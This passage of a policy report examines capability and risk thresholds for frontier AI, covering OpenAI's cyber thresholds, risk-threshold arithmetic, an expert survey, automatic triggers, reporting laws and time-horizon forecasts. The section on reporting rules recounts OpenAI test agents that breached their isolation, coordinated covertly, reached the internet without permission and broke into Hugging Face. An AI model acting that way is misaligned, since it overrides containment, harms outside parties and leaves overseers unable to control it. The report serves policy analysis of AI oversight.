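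Questions about policies need more caution. Suppose forecasters expect more AI accidents if a government passes a strict reporting law than if it doesn't. This may be because legislators are more likely to pass such a law after a scare, and because reporting brings more accidents to light, rather than because forecasters think the law causes accidents. A useful question would specify the same level of AI capability and the same method of counting accidents in both cases, so that the law is as close as possible to being the only difference.

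## From a measurement to a government decision

A test result or a forecast has no effect until somebody decides what to do about it. AI companies have made most of those decisions so far, under rules they wrote themselves. Two OpenAI models reached successive cyber capability thresholds about seven months apart in 2026.

### Two cyber thresholds in seven months

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards to require.

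In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a new model as High in cyber capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but made the decision because it couldn't rule it out. An outside test suggests the decision was cautious. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model did well on narrow, well-defined security tasks but completed none of the scenarios in a test called CyScenarioBench.

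The High label changed little for most customers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. Automated monitors also sent high-risk requests to an older, less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave this finding as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only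 a general goal. After further tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the threshold.

Customers noticed the safeguards more this time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action that triggered the safeguards. When a company's own software calls the model, a flagged task stops, so a false alarm could end a job an agent had been working on all night.

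Outside testers supplied some evidence on the earlier model, but OpenAI set both thresholds and decided when its models had reached them. Its wording also changed from "without human intervention" in the definition to "without a person guiding each step" in the September announcement. A model that needed a person's help once a day would fit the announcement's wording but not the definition's. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for the public, but a regulator enforcing the threshold would have to decide which wording applied.

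The burden of proof can matter even more than the wording. Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate and a model solves 24 of 60 test tasks. Its score is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 28 to 52 percent. The model would count as below the threshold under a rule that requires proof of the capability, but above it under a rule that applies unless the developer can show that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI used the second kind of rule for GPT-5.3-Codex. If a law sets a threshold score but doesn't specify who has to prove what, the company can choose between these rules.

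### How much harm is too likely

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but not how much danger society will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare it with a *risk threshold*, which sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

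An invented example shows how a risk threshold might work for AI. A government decides that a new model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Analysts expect 20 criminal groups to attempt such an attack each year. Each group has a 0.01 percent chance of success without the model and a 0.1 percent chance with it, and safeguards stop nine groups in ten from getting the model's help. The added risk is about

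20 × (0.1 − 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.18 percentage points,

which is over the limit. If the developer improves its safeguards until they stop 19 groups in 20, the added risk falls to 0.09 points and the release can go ahead.

The calculation is useful because it requires the government to state how much risk it will tolerate and gives the developer a reason to improve its safeguards. But every input is a guess. With 50 groups instead of 20, the added risk would be 0.225 points even with the better safeguards. A developer that wants to release its model also has an incentive to choose the lower number of groups.

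Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. In the example, with the original safeguards, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.05 points before the added risk reached the limit. Evaluators would then look for a test result that corresponds to that increase, and the developer would base its everyday decisions on that test. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates become more reliable, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them.

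Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the comparison with AI developers at a workshop held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD. The OECD's summary, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gives two reasons why those industries' methods transfer poorly to AI. AI systems keep changing, so there is little history of accidents to learn from, and the same system can serve thousands of purposes. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair reply to the point about missing data, but a weaker one to the point about varied uses, because a reactor can harm the public in only a few ways.

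### What the experts agreed on

The survey by Schuett and colleagues is the best evidence of what specialists want from thresholds, though it dates from September and October 2024. They invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and only about 115 people answered the later ones.

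| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| It is unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities | 1.13 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

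Nearly all participants agreed that companies should not set thresholds alone, though that is largely what happened with Astra. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers and the people most at risk. They also supported having accredited outsiders check whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.28) more than having companies do it (0.79).

Support for stopping work depended on how the question described the threshold. Participants strongly agreed (1.27) that a company should pause after crossing a *red line*, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They agreed less strongly (0.83) that it should pause after crossing a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out release. That statement was not among the five that divided participants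 most, so the zero probably reflects weak opinions more than strong opposing ones.

Astra shows that the response to a dangerous capability depends on the type of threshold it crosses. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several red lines, including one against any AI system that can independently carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses. A model that meets OpenAI's Critical definition would seem to cross that line or come very close to it. Most of the survey's participants wanted development to pause at a red line, but OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards for the same ability and allows release once they are in place.

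Participants from private companies were also less supportive of requiring a company to notify an independent public body after it crosses a capability threshold. They gave this statement an average score of 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. If notification were voluntary, a government would depend on this less supportive group to report.

### Should a threshold act by itself?

A major advantage of an automatic trigger is that officials choose the response before they know whose product it will affect. Once a developer has spent billions on a model and a competitor is about to release its own, everyone involved has a reason to decide that the result is ambiguous. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits fixed beforehand discourage this motivated reasoning and make it more likely that someone acts on a worrying estimate. Automatic triggers could also speed up the response. Chan,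 Winter and colleagues expect rapid AI progress to outpace ordinary policymaking, so governments would need measures prepared in advance that they could activate as evidence arrived.

The main objection is that nobody knows where to set the level. A threshold written in 2024 would probably have relied on tests that the best models have since saturated. People can also dispute what a threshold means just when it starts to matter. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, led to a disagreement over whether 1.97 should count as less than 2. An automatic rule would have made this a legal question. A fixed measure also gives developers a reason to optimise for it, a problem the survey's participants recognised (1.20).

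Triggers can also be misused. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. A fixed rule offers some protection because it applies to every company, but only if officials can't choose which companies to test.

Counting the cost of the response resolves much of the dispute. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models a year, two of which are above the threshold. Its test flags 90 percent of the models above the threshold and 10 percent of those below it. On average, it will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones a year, so half its alarms will be false. If each alarm leads to $200,000 of extra testing, the false ones cost $360,000 a year. If each instead leads to a three-month halt that costs a developer $500 million, the false ones cost $900 million a year.

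With error rates like these, automatic notification and further testing are easy to justify. An automatic halt is justified only if the harm it might prevent is enormous, which it could be for some capabilities. As a compromise, a strict safeguard could be the default after an alarm, and a named official could lift it only by publishing the reasons. The company would then have to argue for an exception while the safeguard stayed in place.

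### Thresholds for automated AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The signatories didn't specify what pacing would involve. In an Institute for Progress paper, Fist and colleagues try to define the term. Under their proposal, the government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research, protection against misuse, or wider use of existing AI.

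The paper leaves the actual levels to guidelines that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would write after consulting companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs and how companies should divide resources between capability and safety. The Institute for Progress wants a plan in place before anyone needs it, but doesn't claim that AI research is automated enough today to justify pacing.

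Under the paper's "if-then" commitments, exceeding a risk threshold would lead only to "consideration" of moving resources. In this report's terms, the threshold is a signpost rather than a trigger. Companies could exceed it and then spend months discussing what that meant. However, a looser commitment is easier to agree on, and officials could attach firmer responses to it later.

The best argument for setting thresholds early is that people who disagree about the future can still agree on them. Someone who thinks AI will never speed up research fivefold loses little by accepting limits that apply only if it does, and someone who fears such a speed-up gets protection from it. But both sides have to trust the measure. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible for the change in Anthropic's pace, so people would have disagreed immediately about whether it had crossed a threshold of 2,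 but it clearly would not have crossed a threshold of 5. A higher threshold is easier to judge but leaves less time to respond, so governments could reserve the most burdensome responses for high thresholds and start lighter ones, such as monthly reports, at much lower thresholds.

The Institute for Progress cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI automates over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but accepts that even full automation might not speed up progress. If it did not, crossing a threshold based only on the automated share of research would matter to a government worried about human control, but not to one worried mainly about speed.

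For questions of control, Pistillo and colleagues suggest measures that are closer to an alarm. One is the time between an AI agent doing something suspicious and a person fixing the problem. If an incident at a company produced 5,000 warnings and its staff could review 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but a government could treat a sudden rise in this delay as a sign that people were losing track of what the agents were doing. Pistillo and colleagues also propose that each company list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run, and report any case in which an agent made one.

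### Who has to report what

These thresholds can work only if the government receives the figures. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes current information on automated AI research as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. The laws in force cover developers based on compute, and they contain much less about what those developers do with AI internally.

| Rule | Status | What it asks about AI used inside the company |
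|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published safety framework that covers internal models; protection for whistleblowers; no figures on automated research |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | A published safety framework that covers internal models; no figures on automated research |
| EU Code of Practice | Promise by the companies that sign | Safety and security reports on models, sent to the AI Office; little on automated research |
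| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | How the company reviews risks before using a model internally; regular confidential reports to the Commerce Department; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, June 2026 | Reports on internal models, including some that can speed up AI research |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, May 2025 | Stronger protection for staff who report dangers or violations |
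| California Government Operations Agency | Recommendation, November 2026 | How far AI has automated the company's research |

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cyber test, supposedly in isolation from one another. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Progress, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours explicitly covers those associated with internal use.

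The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to treating automated research as a reportable event in itself. It covers an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The "unprompted" condition could exclude most of what a government wants to know about, because researchers give their agents instructions. A company could argue that an agent that redesigned its training methods had been prompted to do so. "Materially" has the same weakness as "significant", since the quoted text attaches no number to it.

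Some bills would also give officials emergency authority to intervene. Pistillo and colleagues report that the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce, while a separate AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Either secretary would need to know about an emergency in time to act. Any federal bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

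Experts disagree about whether the law should require companies to report figures on automation. Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider compulsory, standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of AI progress. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish much of the same information but opposes a legal duty to do so, and would limit compulsory public disclosure to how they manage risk. It also suggests that CAISI place its own staff inside the companies, with a budget of at least $84 million a year, which could give the government many of the figures without a reporting law.

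Compulsory reporting seems necessary for a threshold to have consequences, because a company about to cross one has a good reason to stop volunteering the data. Even when a company cooperates, outside access can be limited. METR's assessment of Anthropic was originally going to verify how much computing the company devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped from the plan midway. Confidential reports to a government would address companies' legitimate worry about competitors, though the public would then have to trust that officials were reading them.

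### How much warning a measurement gives

Even a government with good data has to judge how long it has left. Suppose it wants new safeguards in place by the time an AI model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The safeguards take six months to prepare. METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. If time horizons double every four months, the time remaining is

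months = 4 × log₂(40 / current horizon).

| Reading of the same measurement | Time to 40 hours | Expected date | What a planner would do in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 8.9 months | January 2027 | Start within three months and finish on time |
| 16 hours | 5.3 months | September 2026 | Start at once and arrange temporary protection for the last few weeks |
| 55 hours | None | Already passed | Use emergency measures now and test the model to confirm |

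The interval covers nearly 11 months of progress, almost twice as long as the preparations take. The doubling time also adds uncertainty. Starting from 16 hours, the wait is four months if horizons double every three months, and just over nine months if they double every seven months.

The success rate in the definition matters as much as either. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80 percent success was about four hours. If that horizon also doubled every four months, it would reach 40 hours in about 13 months, in May 2027. A security agency would plan by the dates in the table, while an employer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised has until at least 2027.

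Planners can use different readings for different decisions. If starting the safeguards too early wastes $20 million and lacking them when the threshold is reached costs $500 million, starting is worthwhile once the chance of needing them that soon exceeds 4 percent. The upper end of the interval is a reasonable guide for a decision like that. A government would want much stronger evidence before shutting down a company's research, and might wait until even the lower end had passed the threshold. OpenAI's willingness to act on what it couldn't rule out made sense for GPT-5.3-Codex partly because the safeguards burdened its customers so little.

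A government can also work backwards from the time it needs to respond. If a response takes six months, during which the horizon doubles one and a half times, preparations for a 40-hour threshold should begin when the best model reaches about 14 hours (40 / 2^1.5). If testing a model and publishing the result take another two months, preparations should begin at 10 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 10 hours in February 2026, with a measured horizon of 12 hours.

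As of early December 2026, models have already passed the 40-hour threshold according to two of the three readings, and are about a month from it according to the third. A government that had waited for a more precise estimate would have used up its preparation time. It would now do best to test the newest models directly on tasks longer than 40 hours while putting temporary safeguards in place.
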